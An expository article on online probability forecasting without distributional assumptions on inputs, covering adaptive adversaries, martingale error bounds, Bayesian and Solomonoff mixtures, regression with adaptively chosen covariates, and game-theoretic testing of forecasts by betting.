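# Online prediction when the inputs follow no fixed probability law

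## The forecasting protocol and what is usually assumed about its inputs

Online prediction is the study of forecasts made one after another, where the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. It belongs mainly to statistics and learning theory, and it overlaps with the philosophy of probability, where people argue about what makes a probability forecast right. For example, a weather forecaster reads the air pressure, humidity, wind and day's rainfall at a station each evening, states a probability of rain for the next day, and finds out a day later whether it rained. Most textbook guarantees for such a forecaster assume that the readings and the rain are drawn jointly from a single probability distribution. Weather data rarely satisfy this assumption, and in many other settings nobody can say what distribution, if any, the data come from. Only some of the guarantees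 still hold without it.

### The protocol

Two players, Forecaster and Reality, meet in an endless series of rounds. In round n:

1. Reality announces an input x_n.
2. Forecaster announces a forecast p_n, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Reality announces the outcome y_n, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

The input, which statisticians also call a covariate, is the data the forecaster has when she makes her forecast. The forecast is the probability she assigns to rain. Both players remember every earlier move. *Predictions as statements and decisions* (Vovk, 2018), based on a talk Vovk gave in 2006, sets out the protocol for far more general inputs, outcomes and predictions. It also lets x_n contain the round number and the earlier outcomes, and much of the difficulty with inputs comes from this.

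A loss function measures how bad each forecast was once the outcome is known. Under squared loss, (p_n − y_n)², a forecast of 30 per cent has a loss of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. A prediction rule is a fixed mapping from inputs to forecasts, such as "70 per cent whenever the pressure is under 1,000 hectopascals, otherwise 20 per cent". The forecaster need not follow any one rule and can change her method every evening in light of what has happened.

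A probability law, or distribution, assigns probabilities consistently to everything that can happen within some domain. That domain can be tomorrow's rain alone, given tonight's readings, or the readings and the rain as a pair, or the entire future of both. In *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, Vovk (2018) splits Reality into two players, one who picks the input and one who picks the outcome. He does this to make his theorems convenient to state, but the split also lets one restrict the second player while leaving the first entirely free.

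### Five assumptions, from strong to weak

1. **Independent draws from one law.** Each day's pair (x_n, y_n) comes from the same distribution, and no day carries information about any other. Statistical learning theory starts here. For rain the assumption is plainly false, since wet spells last for days and January's readings do not look like July's.
2. **A joint distribution over the whole sequence.** One law covers x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and everything after. Days may now depend on one another, seasons may turn and the climate may drift.
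3. **Inputs as fixed constants.** Only the rain is random. The readings are numbers in a table that was complete before the first forecast. Regression textbooks call this a fixed design.
4. **A conditional law for outcomes only.** Given tonight's readings and the whole past, rain tomorrow has a definite probability. How the readings came about is left open.
5. **No law at all.** Reality picks readings and rain without any restriction.

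The middle of the list is not strictly ordered. A table of constants is formally a degenerate joint distribution, with all the probability for the inputs on one sequence. It is lower on the list because it requires no probabilistic knowledge of barometers, but it adds the requirement that the table not depend on the rain.

Vovk points out that when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed probability law, two useful properties hold more or less automatically. Any reasonable prediction rule has a continuous rule close to it (one whose forecast changes only slightly when the inputs change slightly), and nearly all the probability for the inputs lies inside a bounded region. Without the law, he has to require continuity and boundedness explicitly, so his forecaster competes only with continuous rules, and her guarantee applies only if the inputs stay within bounds. Anyone who drops the law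 should therefore expect to need other conditions, usually on the prediction rules or the range of the data.

Some work makes assumptions between these extremes. Bilodeau and Negrea (2020) say that guarantees should ideally "hold regardless of the true nature of the data". They measure how far a sequence departs from independent draws, then ask whether a single method can do as well as possible at every degree of departure. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, study a similar range by restricting what Reality may do. In one of their cases, the inputs come from a fixed law while the outcomes are as bad as possible for the learner. They find that how the inputs arise determines how hard the problem is, regardless of how the outcomes arise. This is a good reason to examine assumptions about the inputs closely, although textbooks tend to mention them only briefly.

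### Why Vovk leaves the inputs free of probabilities

Vovk argues briefly against assuming a probability law for the inputs, in a passage about testing forecasts. Standard statistical tests apply to a distribution and an observation, so using them to test a forecaster requires combining all the inputs and outcomes into one long observation and putting a single distribution over it. This gives the inputs probabilities as well, and Vovk would rather "keep them free of any probabilities". He also rejects treating the inputs as constants, because they may depend on earlier outcomes.

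Both options create problems for the rain forecaster. With a joint distribution, she must assign probabilities to the inputs as well as to rain. If the station reports ten quantities, each at one of a hundred levels, a single evening has 100^10, or 10^20, possible inputs. She wanted to state one number a day, but now she needs a probability for every possible input, and a new set for each later evening given everything before it. To choose these probabilities, she has to consider when a technician will replace the barometer and whether the town will buy a radar. A test may also reject her joint distribution because the pressure readings were very improbable under it, even if all her rain forecasts were fine. Vovk adds that finding a suitable distribution might take a lot of computation.

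For some theorems, it is reasonable to assume a joint distribution that nobody can write down, because the proof only needs it to exist. This assumption is harder to defend when the inputs react to the forecasts. Suppose the station takes an extra midnight reading whenever the forecaster says something close to 50 per cent. The distribution of the readings then depends on her method, so two ways of forecasting can't be compared under a single law of the weather data fixed in advance.

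Treating the readings as constants also causes a problem, because Tuesday's input includes whether it rained on Monday. If that entry is a constant, so is Monday's rain, and a forecast of 30 per cent for Monday no longer refers to anything uncertain. The forecaster could remove past rainfall from her inputs, but she would lose useful data, and the inputs would still depend on past rain through humidity, which rises after rain, and through the habits of the staff.

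A small calculation shows how much the staff's choices can bias an analysis that treats the inputs as constants. Suppose it rains each day with probability 1/2, regardless of earlier weather, and the staff send up a weather balloon every evening until the first wet day, then stop. If the balloon evenings had been fixed in advance, rain would follow half of them on average. Under the staff's actual habit, the balloon period always contains exactly one wet day, at its end. It lasts one day with probability 1/2, two days with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. The average share of wet days is therefore 1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/8 + … = ln 2, or about 69 per cent. An analyst who treated the balloon evenings as constants and averaged this share over many such seasons would wrongly conclude that rain is more likely than not after a balloon evening, and would mark down a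 forecaster who had correctly given a 50 per cent chance every time.

Treating the inputs as constants is harmless in some cases, such as when the only input is the date, which rain can't alter. For richer inputs, Vovk instead assumes nothing about where they come from and holds Forecaster responsible only for the probabilities she gives for the outcomes. A third player, Skeptic, can test those probabilities by betting against them.

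### What an adversary may know

When no law governs the sequence, learning theorists usually speak of an adversary who chooses it. An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence before the first round. An adaptive adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the earlier rounds, and a stronger one also sees the current forecast before choosing. Vovk's protocol permits this last kind. In *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, he calls this feature unusual for probability forecasting and says that his results allow it without extra work. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a tutorial on methods that descend from Vovk's, also permits it. Such an adversary can choose rain whenever the forecast probability of rain is below 50 per cent and a dry day otherwise. If rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, every forecast then misses by at least one half.

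These differences disappear, though, when the forecaster never randomises. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) explains, in a remark on its own setting, that theorists assume the adversary knows the learner's algorithm, so if the algorithm is deterministic, the adversary can simulate the entire game beforehand. It then knows every forecast and can write down the worst sequence in advance.

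The distinctions therefore matter only when the forecaster randomizes, for example by choosing at random between 40 and 60 per cent. The order of moves then matters. In the game that Rakhlin and colleagues analyse, the forecaster first chooses a distribution over predictions, then the adversary moves, and then the forecaster draws a prediction from the distribution. The adversary knows the distribution when it moves, but not which prediction will be drawn.

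Even here, an adversary sometimes does just as well by committing early. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that when the learner's goal is low regret (her loss compared with that of the best rule in hindsight), the adversary has an optimal strategy that ignores her moves. They warn that the proof depends on that goal. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a weaker form of calibration, in which neighbouring forecasts count as nearly the same. Its adversary simulates the game before it begins, using the forecaster's expected predictions in place of her actual ones. This shows that the limit on what a forecaster can achieve against an adaptive adversary also holds for some sequence fixed in advance, and so against an oblivious adversary.

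In other problems, an adaptive adversary may be harder to handle than one that fixes its queries in advance. Yan (2026), in *Private Prediction via Shrinkage*, studies a predictor that must answer many queries without revealing the private examples it learned from. If the adversary fixes the queries in advance, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of queries, for any class of rules that is learnable in the ordinary statistical sense. Against an adaptive adversary, Yan proves a bound of this kind only for halfspaces, rules that divide the space of inputs in two with a flat boundary, and leaves other classes open. The proof for fixed queries relies on the fact that a fixed list admits a limited number of answer patterns, and each hard query has an even chance of eliminating at least half of those that remain. This argument does not carry over to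 an adversary that chooses queries as it goes along, because there is then no fixed set of patterns to eliminate.

*Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) describes a game against "a malevolent intelligent nature", but this adversary is a proof device. A bound that holds against an opponent trying to break it holds for every sequence, so it applies to weather data without assuming that the weather reacts to forecasts.

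The same logic limits the negative results. A theorem that prediction is impossible against an adversary shows that some sequence defeats the forecaster, but not that she will ever meet one like it. Similarly, Vovk expects that a forecaster using his methods would seldom need to randomise if Reality is neutral rather than an active opponent, though he offers this as an intuition that still needs a formal statement.

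### Three kinds of guarantee

Guarantees for the forecaster may concern calibration, coverage or regret. Her forecasts are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that, for example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she said 30 per cent. If she gives an interval for the amount of rain instead of a probability, coverage is the share of days on which the true amount falls inside the interval. Regret is her total loss minus the total loss of the best rule in a benchmark class, a set of rules chosen for comparison, on the same sequence of readings and rain.

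Comparing losses "on the same sequence" is fair only on the assumption that her forecasts don't affect the rain, which makes her what Vovk calls a small decision maker. If her forecasts changed the weather, following the benchmark rule would have led to a different sequence, and regret would no longer measure what she lost by not following it.

How much it matters whether the inputs follow a probability law depends on which guarantee the forecaster wants. Vovk's algorithms guarantee a slightly smoothed form of calibration without assuming a law for the inputs or outcomes. Without such a law, however, low regret can be impossible even against very simple rules. If the benchmark class contains every rule of the form "rain when the pressure is below c", an adversary who can choose the pressures to unlimited precision can make the forecaster's regret grow in proportion to the number of days.

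## Arbitrary inputs when outcomes still follow a conditional law

Suppose that rain follows a conditional law given the readings, but nobody knows how the readings arise. The staff may choose them at random, by habit, or maliciously. Assuming only this much makes forecasts very little worse, but it can do a good deal more harm to estimates of the coefficients in a weather formula.

### The errors of a correct forecast form a martingale

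If a forecaster knows the conditional law and announces it, her forecast p_n is the true probability that y_n = 1 given the past and x_n. Her error y_n − p_n equals 1 − p_n with probability p_n and −p_n with probability 1 − p_n, so its expected value is p_n(1 − p_n) − (1 − p_n)p_n = 0.

A martingale is a running total whose expected next change, given the past, is zero. The total error S_n = (y_1 − p_1) + … + (y_n − p_n) is a martingale. At each step, a rule picks x_n, perhaps at random, and the expected error is zero for every input it could pick. Averaging over the possible inputs shows that the expected error is also zero before x_n is known, whatever probabilities the rule gives those inputs.

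The expected total error is still zero when the balloon staff of the previous section launch every evening until the first wet day. Each balloon period contains one wet day and lasts two days on average, so forecasts of 50 per cent also add up to one wet day on average. The misleading figure of 69 per cent came from dividing the number of wet days by the length of the period, which depends on the rain.

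A martingale with small steps rarely strays far. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality makes this exact, and the version needed here has a short proof:

1. The error in round n lies between −p_n and 1 − p_n, an interval of length 1. By a standard lemma of Hoeffding's, the expected value of exp(λ(y_n − p_n)), given the past and x_n, is then at most exp(λ²/8) for any number λ.
2. Multiplying these bounds round by round gives an expected value of at most exp(Nλ²/8) for exp(λS_N).
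3. A non-negative quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c. Hence S_N reaches t with probability at most exp(Nλ²/8 − λt), and the choice λ = 4t/N turns this into exp(−2t²/N).
4. The same argument covers large negative totals, so |S_N| reaches t with probability at most 2 exp(−2t²/N).

For 10,000 rounds this probability is 5 per cent when t is about 136, so with 95 per cent probability the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by less than 0.0136. A cruder version of the inequality, which uses only the fact that no error exceeds 1 in size, gives a bound of 0.027.

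For 10,000 independent tosses of a fair coin, the usual normal approximation gives 0.0098. The gap between that and 0.0136 comes mostly from slack in the inequality, not from freely chosen inputs. The variance of a martingale is the sum of the expected variances of its steps. Here that sum is at most N/4, which is the variance for N fair coin tosses.

The forecaster can also check her record on part of the data. She multiplies each error by a weight between 0 and 1 that she fixes before the outcome, say 1 on evenings with pressure under 1,000 hectopascals and 0 on the rest. These weights amount to stakes in a bet against the forecasts. The same proof applies, and the limit on the total error is still 136. This limit is weak on a small subset. If only 300 evenings qualify, it allows an average error of 0.45.

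### Two premises, and a selector who peeks

The proof assumes that x_n is chosen before y_n occurs, and that the choice gives no information about y_n beyond what p_n already reflects.

A selector has two fair coins, a penny and a dime. In each round he tosses both out of sight and peeks at the penny. If it shows heads, he presents the penny; otherwise he presents the dime without looking at it. The forecaster sees which coin he has presented, predicts a 50 per cent chance of heads because both coins are fair, and then learns how it landed. Every penny he presents is heads, as are half the dimes, so heads come up in 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 of the rounds. After 10,000 rounds her total error is about 2,500, nearly twenty times the 136 computed above.

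The protocol alone does not rule this out, because he announces the coin before he reveals the toss. But the toss has already happened, and his choice of coin reveals the result. If he picks the coin first and then tosses it, both premises hold, and the long-run frequency of heads is one half whatever scheme he uses to pick coins.

Small leaks of information also matter. Suppose he never looks, but an informant tells him how the penny landed and is right 55 per cent of the time. He presents the penny when the informant says heads. The pennies she sees then land heads 55 per cent of the time, and the overall frequency is 52.5 per cent. The total error after 10,000 rounds is about 250, which is still well outside the limit.

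The theorem still holds even if the selector peeks, provided p_n is the probability of heads given x_n *when this selector chooses the inputs*. A forecaster who knew the trick would say 100 per cent for a penny and 50 per cent for a dime, and her errors would form a martingale again. But she would have to know how the selector works, and assuming only a conditional law was meant to avoid that requirement. Under the no-leak premise, the same forecasts are correct however the inputs are chosen.

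At the weather station, information about the outcome might leak into the choice of inputs if the staff send up a balloon whenever the radar shows rain approaching and the forecaster never sees the radar. A law that correctly predicts the probability of rain from pressure and humidity will then predict too low a probability on balloon evenings. Even if she notices the excess rain, she can't tell from the totals whether her law is wrong or the staff are using information she doesn't have.

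Researchers who study regression with sequentially chosen inputs include assumptions about the inputs and noise in their definitions. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, require each input to depend only on the past and the noise in the outcome to be independent of both the input and the past. They state this independence explicitly because an earlier statement of their problem had left it implicit, and they note that it holds whenever the selector uses only past observations and randomness independent of the noise. Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, require only that the noise have mean zero and constant variance given the past.

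### Learning which law is true

A forecaster rarely knows the conditional law. Suppose she has a list of candidate laws P_1, …, P_K, each of which gives a probability of rain for any past and any input. She gives candidate k a prior weight w_k, with the weights adding up to 1. Each evening she forecasts the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities. Each morning she applies Bayes' rule to the outcome alone, multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to what happened and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

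Her loss in a round is the log-loss, −ln of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 30 per cent costs 1.20 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry. Write q_n for the probability she gave to the outcome of round n, and P_k(y_n) for the probability candidate k gave to it. The rescaling factor each morning is exactly q_n, so the factors multiply up to

q_1 q_2 … q_N = w_1 P_1(y_1)…P_1(y_N) + … + w_K P_K(y_1)…P_K(y_N).

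No term on the right is negative, so the left side is at least as large as any single term. Taking −ln of both sides gives, for every candidate k,

her total log-loss ≤ candidate k's total log-loss + ln(1/w_k).

This bound follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for every sequence of inputs and outcomes, including one that an adversary picks after seeing her forecasts. It is therefore already a regret bound that needs no probability assumptions. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, the total excess over any number of rounds is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms).

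Now suppose that the outcomes do follow a conditional law and that it is one of the candidates. Given the past and x_n, the expected excess of the forecaster's log-loss over the true candidate's is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her forecast from the truth, which is never negative. Summed over all rounds, the expected divergences are at most ln(1/w), where w is the true candidate's prior weight. This bound is 6.9 in the example. The divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities, so each round in which she misses the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to the sum of the divergences. The expected number of such rounds is therefore at most about 345, no matter how many rounds there are.

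The input-choosing rule has dropped out, and it helps to see where. A more orthodox Bayesian would put a probability on everything, including the inputs. Let R(x_n) be the probability that the selector picks x_n given the past. Under candidate k, the whole record then has probability

R(x_1) P_k(y_1) × R(x_2) P_k(y_2) × … × R(x_N) P_k(y_N).

To get the updated weight of candidate k, the Bayesian multiplies this by w_k and divides by the sum of the same expression over all candidates. The factor R(x_1)…R(x_N) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Two Bayesians who agree on the candidates will therefore make the same forecasts, even if they disagree completely about the staff.

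The cancellation fails if R differs from one candidate to another. Staff who know the true law might choose readings in a way that reveals it, which makes the inputs evidence about the law. A forecaster who ignores this evidence loses information but keeps her guarantee, since the bound above holds on every sequence. Only a leak about y_n itself would hurt her, because the candidate assumed to be true would then be false.

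Her guarantee covers her forecasts, not whether she will find out which candidate is true. If two laws disagree only about evenings of low pressure, and the staff never show her such an evening, she will never be able to decide between them, but she will still forecast well.

### Every computable pattern at once

The list of candidates can include every computer program, as it does in Solomonoff induction, which dates from around 1960. A program of k bits gets weight 2^(−k), and M(z) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string z. The forecast for the bit after z comes from comparing M(z0) with M(z1). No computer can carry this out exactly, so results about it concern what is possible in principle.

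The standard guarantee is that these forecasts converge to the true probabilities if a computable distribution generates the whole sequence. To apply the method to inputs and outcomes, one alternates them in a single string, so the guarantee requires a computable joint distribution that covers the inputs too. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) object to this requirement in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, using the example of character recognition. A simple rule may well map each image to its letter, but there is no good reason to expect the images themselves to follow a simple, or even computable, law. In their simplest example, the odd bits of a string are arbitrary and each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, so even a child would soon learn to predict the even bits.

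Solomonoff induction, if normalised, provably learns to predict the bits of a string that follow a computable rule, even when the other bits are arbitrary. Suppose a computable function f looks at the string so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains, and that it is right whenever it predicts. Then, on the bits that f predicts, the normalised forecast's probability for the correct bit tends to 1. The function only has to give an answer on the initial segments of the actual string.

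In the proof, any program that continues the string with the wrong bit breaks the pattern at that point, and since f is computable, one can cut off the program's output there. The resulting programs behave like descriptions of single finite strings, and the weight of such descriptions becomes negligible relative to M along any infinite string. The 2011 paper cited a private communication for this last fact. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) found no public proof of it and supplied one in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, using a game in which one player assigns weights to strings and the other must respond.

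Normalising matters because some programs print a few bits and then halt or loop forever. Their weight goes to the possibility that the string ends, so the plain probabilities M(z0)/M(z) and M(z1)/M(z) add up to less than 1. Normalising means dividing by M(z0) + M(z1) instead of M(z). Lattimore and colleagues construct a string of repeated bits on which the plain forecast for the even bits fails to converge to 1. The forecast stays above some positive constant, though, so the plain version might still serve for guessing the more likely bit. The result surprised them because earlier theorems had not depended on normalisation.

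They also asked how fast the forecasts converge, and hoped to bound the total error on the predicted bits in terms of the complexity of f. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that no such bound exists, because the total error can be infinite even for repeated bits. It grows very slowly, however, and the sum is always finite if each error is first raised to any power above 1. Their bound on this sum is exponential in the length of the program for the pattern, but polynomial for classification rules that run within a fixed time limit.

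An example with sunrises illustrates the infinite total. The even positions of a sequence hold a 0 for each sunrise, and the odd positions hold bits that a black box prints, one a day. The forecast probability that the sun fails to rise tomorrow tends to zero. But for some outputs of the box it falls so slowly that the probability of the sun rising forever, given the box's bits as they come, is zero. Without the box, that probability tends to 1. Every computable distribution gives such outputs probability zero, so someone who meets a random or computable box need not worry about them.

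The problem disappears if the mixture assigns no probabilities to the inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe an "online" version of Solomonoff induction, introduced by earlier authors, whose candidates give probabilities only to outcomes. Revealing an input therefore leaves the probability of the record unchanged. When the successive forecasts are multiplied, each numerator cancels with the next denominator, leaving no factor for the probability of the inputs. If a k-bit program computes the correct outcome from the input, the total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, on every sequence of inputs. This is the mixture bound with prior weight 2^(−k). For a 100-bit program, the bound is about 69 plus the constant.

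With the same classification rule and the same inputs, a forecaster's total error can be infinite if she predicts the whole string but finite if she predicts only the outcomes. This is a clear argument against modelling inputs that nobody needs to forecast. However, the same paper points out that the online version requires a clear division between inputs and outcomes, which someone worried about several overlapping kinds of catastrophe may not have.

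### Estimating coefficients costs more

Forecasts can be excellent while the forecaster remains ignorant of the law, as with the two laws that differ only at low pressure. For someone who wants the law itself, this is bad news. The best-studied case is least squares. The outcome is now a number, such as millimetres of rain, and follows

y_i = ⟨x_i, θ⟩ + ε_i,

where ⟨x_i, θ⟩ is a weighted sum of the d readings in x_i, the unknown weights form the vector θ, and ε_i is noise with mean zero given the past. The least-squares estimate θ̂ minimises the sum of squared misses. Its error is

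θ̂ − θ = S_n⁻¹ (x_1ε_1 + … + x_nε_n), with S_n = x_1x_1ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ.

The sum in brackets is a martingale whatever rule picks the inputs. But the matrix S_n, which measures how much information the inputs carry in each direction, now also depends on past noise. Dividing by S_n is the same step as dividing by the length of the balloon period, and it can go wrong in the same way.

*Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models* (Lai and Wei, 1982) contains the classical results. As Khamaru and colleagues report them, the estimate converges to the truth if the smallest eigenvalue of S_n, which measures the information in the least explored direction, grows without limit and faster than the logarithm of the largest. This condition is mild, but the usual confidence intervals, which treat the error as approximately normal, require the much stronger condition that S_n approaches a nonrandom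 sequence of matrices. Lai and Wei gave an example where the stronger condition fails, a series in which each value is the previous value plus noise and the statistician regresses each value on the one before.

Khamaru and colleagues show the failure in a simulation with two slot machines that both pay 0.3 on average. The selector picks at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise plays the machine with the better record so far. Across 5,000 runs of 1,000 plays each, the standardised error of the estimated payoff is far from normal, and the usual confidence intervals are not valid. The distribution of the number of plays a machine gets has two separate peaks, because the selector tends to favour one machine or the other. A machine that pays little early on gets few further plays, so its low average is slow to recover.

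Wider intervals restore validity. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, give a confidence set that holds for adaptively chosen inputs when the noise has thin tails, like a normal distribution's. Suppose the statistician wants one particular combination ⟨v, θ⟩ of the coefficients, and the noise has variance 1. An interval's half-width is then a multiplier times a scale that depends on v and the inputs. With fixed inputs and error probability δ, the multiplier is

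√(2 ln(2/δ)).

With adaptive inputs it is

√λ‖θ‖ + √(2 ln(1/δ) + ln(det D_n / det D_0)),

where D_n is S_n plus a small constant λ on the diagonal, which keeps the estimate stable, and D_0 is that constant part alone. To get a feeling for the sizes, take 10 coefficients, 10,000 observations spread evenly over them with inputs of length 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm of the determinants is then 10 ln 1,001, or about 69. The multiplier comes to 8.7 even without the term for the size of θ, against 2.7 for fixed inputs.

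The 2011 set is wider partly because it covers all combinations of coefficients at once. That can't be the only reason, because with fixed inputs and normal noise, a simultaneous guarantee for ten coefficients needs a multiplier of only about 4.3. It was natural to suspect that a better proof would remove the remaining difference.

Lattimore (2023), in *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates*, shows that in general no proof can. His construction is easiest to follow with two coefficients, where y = θ_1a + θ_2b + noise and b is always 1. The statistician wants to estimate θ_1. Either both coefficients are zero, or θ_1 is 1 and θ_2 is unknown. In each round, the selector computes the best current estimate θ̂_2 of θ_2, assuming θ_1 = 1, and sets a = −θ̂_2. If θ_1 is 1, the predicted outcome is −θ̂_2 + θ̂_2 = 0. If both coefficients are zero, it is also 0. The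 data therefore never favour either hypothesis, and the statistician can do no better than guess 1/2 for θ_1.

Lattimore proves this exactly in continuous time, where observations arrive as a stream. With d coefficients besides the disputed one, the best achievable ratio of squared error to the squared scale of the interval is of order d ln(n/d). With fixed inputs, the ratio would be bounded by a constant. The result matches the 2011 bound up to constant factors. It contradicts tighter bounds in two published papers, one of which he co-wrote, and he traces both bounds to errors in the proofs.

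His simulation in ordinary discrete rounds is more striking than the theorem. Both coefficients are zero, yet over 1,000 runs of 100,000 observations each, the estimates of θ_1 cluster around 1. His formulas give rough intervals for these estimates. The information about θ_1 grows only like ln n, about 11.5 here, so the scale is about 1/√11.5 = 0.29. An ordinary 95 per cent interval around 1 would reach down to about 0.4, which excludes the true value of zero. The adaptive interval uses a multiplier of about 4.5, so it would be 1 ± 1.3, which covers zero. Lai and Wei's condition for convergence also fails here, since the smallest eigenvalue grows no faster than the logarithm of the largest.

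Both hypotheses predict 0 in every round, so a forecaster in the same position who mixes them also predicts 0, and her forecasts are as good as if she knew which hypothesis was true. The selector hides θ_1 by choosing inputs for which it doesn't affect the forecasts. This is why the confidence interval needs a correction for adaptive inputs and the mixture bound does not.

Lattimore left the discrete-time case unproved, and Hu and Simchi-Levi have settled a version of it for kernel regression, which replaces the linear formula with a flexible curve or surface. With fixed inputs, the multiplier in kernel regression grows only logarithmically in n under suitable conditions. They build a kernel (the function that determines how smooth the fitted surface must be) and a way of choosing inputs for which the multiplier must grow like n^(1/(4s)), where s measures smoothness. At s = 1, the multiplier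 doubles when the amount of data grows sixteenfold. With probability at least 6/11, the error reaches this order at a point they choose before collecting any data. The known upper bound grows at the same rate, which settles the growth rate for this kernel.

Their kernel includes a linear part, and the selector causes the problem by steering the estimate of the linear coefficient, much as in Lattimore's example. It is not known whether the Matérn and squared exponential kernels have the same problem without a linear part. It is also not known whether another estimator would do better in kernel regression, because their result covers only intervals centred on the standard estimator.

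When the selector isn't hostile, there are two ways to avoid using much wider intervals. Khamaru and colleagues correct the least-squares estimate by adding a weighted sum of its prediction errors, with each weight fixed before the outcome it multiplies. The corrected estimate is approximately normal in large samples under weaker conditions than Lai and Wei's, so ordinary intervals work again. The method still requires Lai and Wei's condition for convergence, so it can't help in Lattimore's example, where the data contain nothing to recover. Alternatively, a statistician who controls the inputs can choose them in batches, settling each batch before she sees any of its outcomes, and compute an interval from one batch alone. The narrow intervals are then valid because the inputs within that batch are constants.

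## Testing forecasts by betting, without a joint distribution

Game-theoretic probability is a version of probability theory built on bets. The previous section assumed a conditional law, which made large total errors improbable. Without a law, "improbable" has no meaning, so game-theoretic probability uses a gambler's capital instead. If a forecaster's average error is large, a gambler who bet against her by a strategy fixed in advance has multiplied his capital.

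### Skeptic's bets

*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, 2018) describes a betting game that includes the inputs. The gambler, called Skeptic, starts with capital K_0 = 1. Each round begins as before, with the input x_n and the forecast p_n. Skeptic then announces a stake s_n, which can be any number, and after that Reality announces the outcome y_n.

The forecast p_n is the price of a ticket that pays y_n, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Skeptic buys s_n tickets, or sells them if s_n is negative, and the outcome changes his capital to K_n = K_{n−1} + s_n(y_n − p_n). At a forecast of 30 per cent, one ticket earns him 0.70 if it rains and loses him 0.30 if it doesn't. He must choose his stakes so that his capital can't fall below zero, whatever Reality does.

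Skeptic can bet only on y_n. Forecaster therefore never has to give a probability for x_n, such as tomorrow's air pressure, and Skeptic can't make money from an unusual reading. Skeptic does see x_n before betting, though, and may use it to choose his bet.

The idea goes back to the French mathematician Jean Ville, who in 1939 derived the laws of probability from the principle that a gambler will not multiply the capital he risks by a large factor. Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, explains why this is equivalent to an older principle, that events of very small probability do not happen. If the prices come from the true probability law, the gambler's expected final capital equals his starting capital. Since his capital is never negative, he multiplies it by 40 or more with probability at most 1/40. Conversely, a ticket that pays 1 if an event of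 probability 1/40 happens costs 1/40, so its buyer multiplies his money by 40 when the event happens.

Ville still took his prices from a probability distribution over the whole sequence. Vovk replaced the distribution with a forecaster who names one price at a time. He and Glenn Shafer rebuilt much of probability theory on this basis in books published in 2001 and 2019.

### A law of large numbers, proved by betting

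Fix a number of rounds N and an error size ε. As before, S_n is the total error after n rounds, with S_0 = 0. Skeptic aims to have at least

C_n = (S_n² + (N − n)/4) / (N²ε²)

after every round n. He starts with C_0 = 1/(4Nε²), and in round n he buys

s_n = (2S_{n−1} + 1 − 2p_n) / (N²ε²)

tickets. The proof that this works takes five steps:

1. Since S_n = S_{n−1} + (y_n − p_n), squaring gives S_n² = S_{n−1}² + 2S_{n−1}(y_n − p_n) + (y_n − p_n)².
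2. The outcome is 0 or 1, so y_n² = y_n. It follows that (y_n − p_n)² = (1 − 2p_n)(y_n − p_n) + p_n(1 − p_n).
3. The last term is at most 1/4, so S_n² grows by at most (2S_{n−1} + 1 − 2p_n)(y_n − p_n) + 1/4. In the same round, (N − n)/4 shrinks by exactly 1/4. Hence C_n − C_{n−1} is at most s_n(y_n − p_n), which is what Skeptic gains.
4. His capital is therefore at least C_n after every round. C_n is never negative, so he never goes broke.
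5. After round N, he has at least C_N = (S_N/N)²/ε². This is 1 or more whenever the average error S_N/N is ε or more in size.

Skeptic has turned 1/(4Nε²) into at least 1, so he has multiplied his money by at least 4Nε². If he starts with capital 1 instead, he multiplies every stake by 4Nε². For N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this factor is 40.

Suppose Forecaster says 30 per cent every day for 1,000 days, and it rains on 400 of them. Skeptic starts with capital 1 and buys 0.0016 tickets on the first day. If the total error has reached 50 by day 500, he has about 10.6 and buys 0.4 tickets a day. He finishes with just over 40. If it had rained on exactly 300 days, he would have finished with 0.16. Because his stakes follow the total error so far, he is betting that Forecaster will keep erring in the same direction, and he loses most of his money if she doesn't.

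Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues use the simpler stake 2S_{n−1}, suitably scaled, which guarantees a factor of only Nε², or 10 in this example. Adding the term 1 − 2p_n raises the factor to 40, the value that follows from a theorem in Shafer (2008), *What is risk?*. Shafer states the result as an upper probability, the smallest starting capital with which Skeptic can be sure of never going into debt and of having at least 1 if the event happens. An average error of 0.1 or more in 1,000 rounds has an upper probability of at most 1/40.

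Skeptic can do far better with more elaborate bets. Hoeffding's lemma, from the previous section, shows that he can hold at least exp(λS_n − nλ²/8) after every round, for any fixed λ. He bets half his money this way with λ = 4ε and half with λ = −4ε, to cover errors in both directions. If the average error over N rounds reaches ε in either direction, he ends with at least exp(2Nε²)/2 times his starting capital, or about 240 million times in the example of a forecaster who misses by 10 points over 1,000 days. The squared-error strategy is easier to follow, but its factor of 40 badly understates the evidence against this forecaster.

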